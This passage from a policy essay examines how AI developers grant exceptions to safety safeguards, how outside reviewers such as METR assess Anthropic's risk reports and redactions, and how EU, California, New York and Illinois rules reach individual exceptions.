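Developers could decide that an amendment loosening a safeguard will not apply to any model already in final testing. That model would have to meet the old rule or get an exception with an end date. A developer could still correct a bad rule, but it would have to admit when it needed the correction for a particular launch.

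### What outside reviewers can do

METR's reviews show that outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

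Under version 3.4, a reviewer's disagreement has no automatic effect, so it doesn't suspend a model or require the executives to decide again. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so the review may come after the decision. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at the report.

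Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Trust requests one, though that review may stay private. It must also arrange one if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold as a company but that Mythos 5.2 had not, so the rule on highly capable models, read literally, might not apply to that model. However, in the policy's plan for the threshold, Anthropic separately promises risk reports with at least one independent review.

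The developer also controls much of what reviewers can publish. Jurkovic and colleagues note that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their October review of its section on misaligned AI. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave much deeper access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

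Developers can more easily justify redacting research secrets than redacting exceptions. A developer can disclose who approved lifting a safeguard for 40 customers for six months without helping a competitor or an attacker. Reviewers should therefore ask for the exception register and publish at least the totals.

### What the law adds

GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. These laws mostly require a developer to publish a framework and follow it, but leave the developer considerable freedom over what it contains.

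The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating risk acceptance. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety chapter, developers must define in advance which risks they consider acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that definition. They must justify the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

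Developers that sign the code must also assess their frameworks at least once a year and record any time they did not follow them, and why. The record might not include exceptions that a framework allows, because granting one counts as following the framework.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law requires developers to disclose these changes but does not prohibit changes that weaken the framework. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

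Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of California law. Calvin also objects that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei again defends this on grounds of flexibility.

The voluntary policy may still matter legally, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that concealed a known filter gap in a risk report could violate that ban. Anthropic's February report left out a gap that the company says it had not yet discovered, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

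New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar approach. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An exception that causes no incident would not trigger such a report.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits could cover individual exceptions, but only if auditors test how a developer applied its framework in particular cases, rather than just confirming that the required documents exist.

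| Rule | Does it reach an individual exception? |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the exception breaks the framework or makes a model's risk unacceptable |
| California SB 53 | Only if it breaks the published framework, makes a public statement misleading or leads to a reportable incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly through the published framework or a reportable incident |
| Illinois audits | Possibly, depending on what auditors test |

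If a developer's framework allowed exemptions for vetted users, none of these rules would normally require it to report the vaccine laboratory's exemption. A developer could change that by writing the conditions for exceptions into the framework it publishes to comply with the law. If the framework required a named signer, an end date and working log reviews, a forgotten exemption would become a legal violation. Regulators therefore have good reason to want such conditions in the framework, but the added legal risk gives a cautious company lawyer good reason to leave them out.
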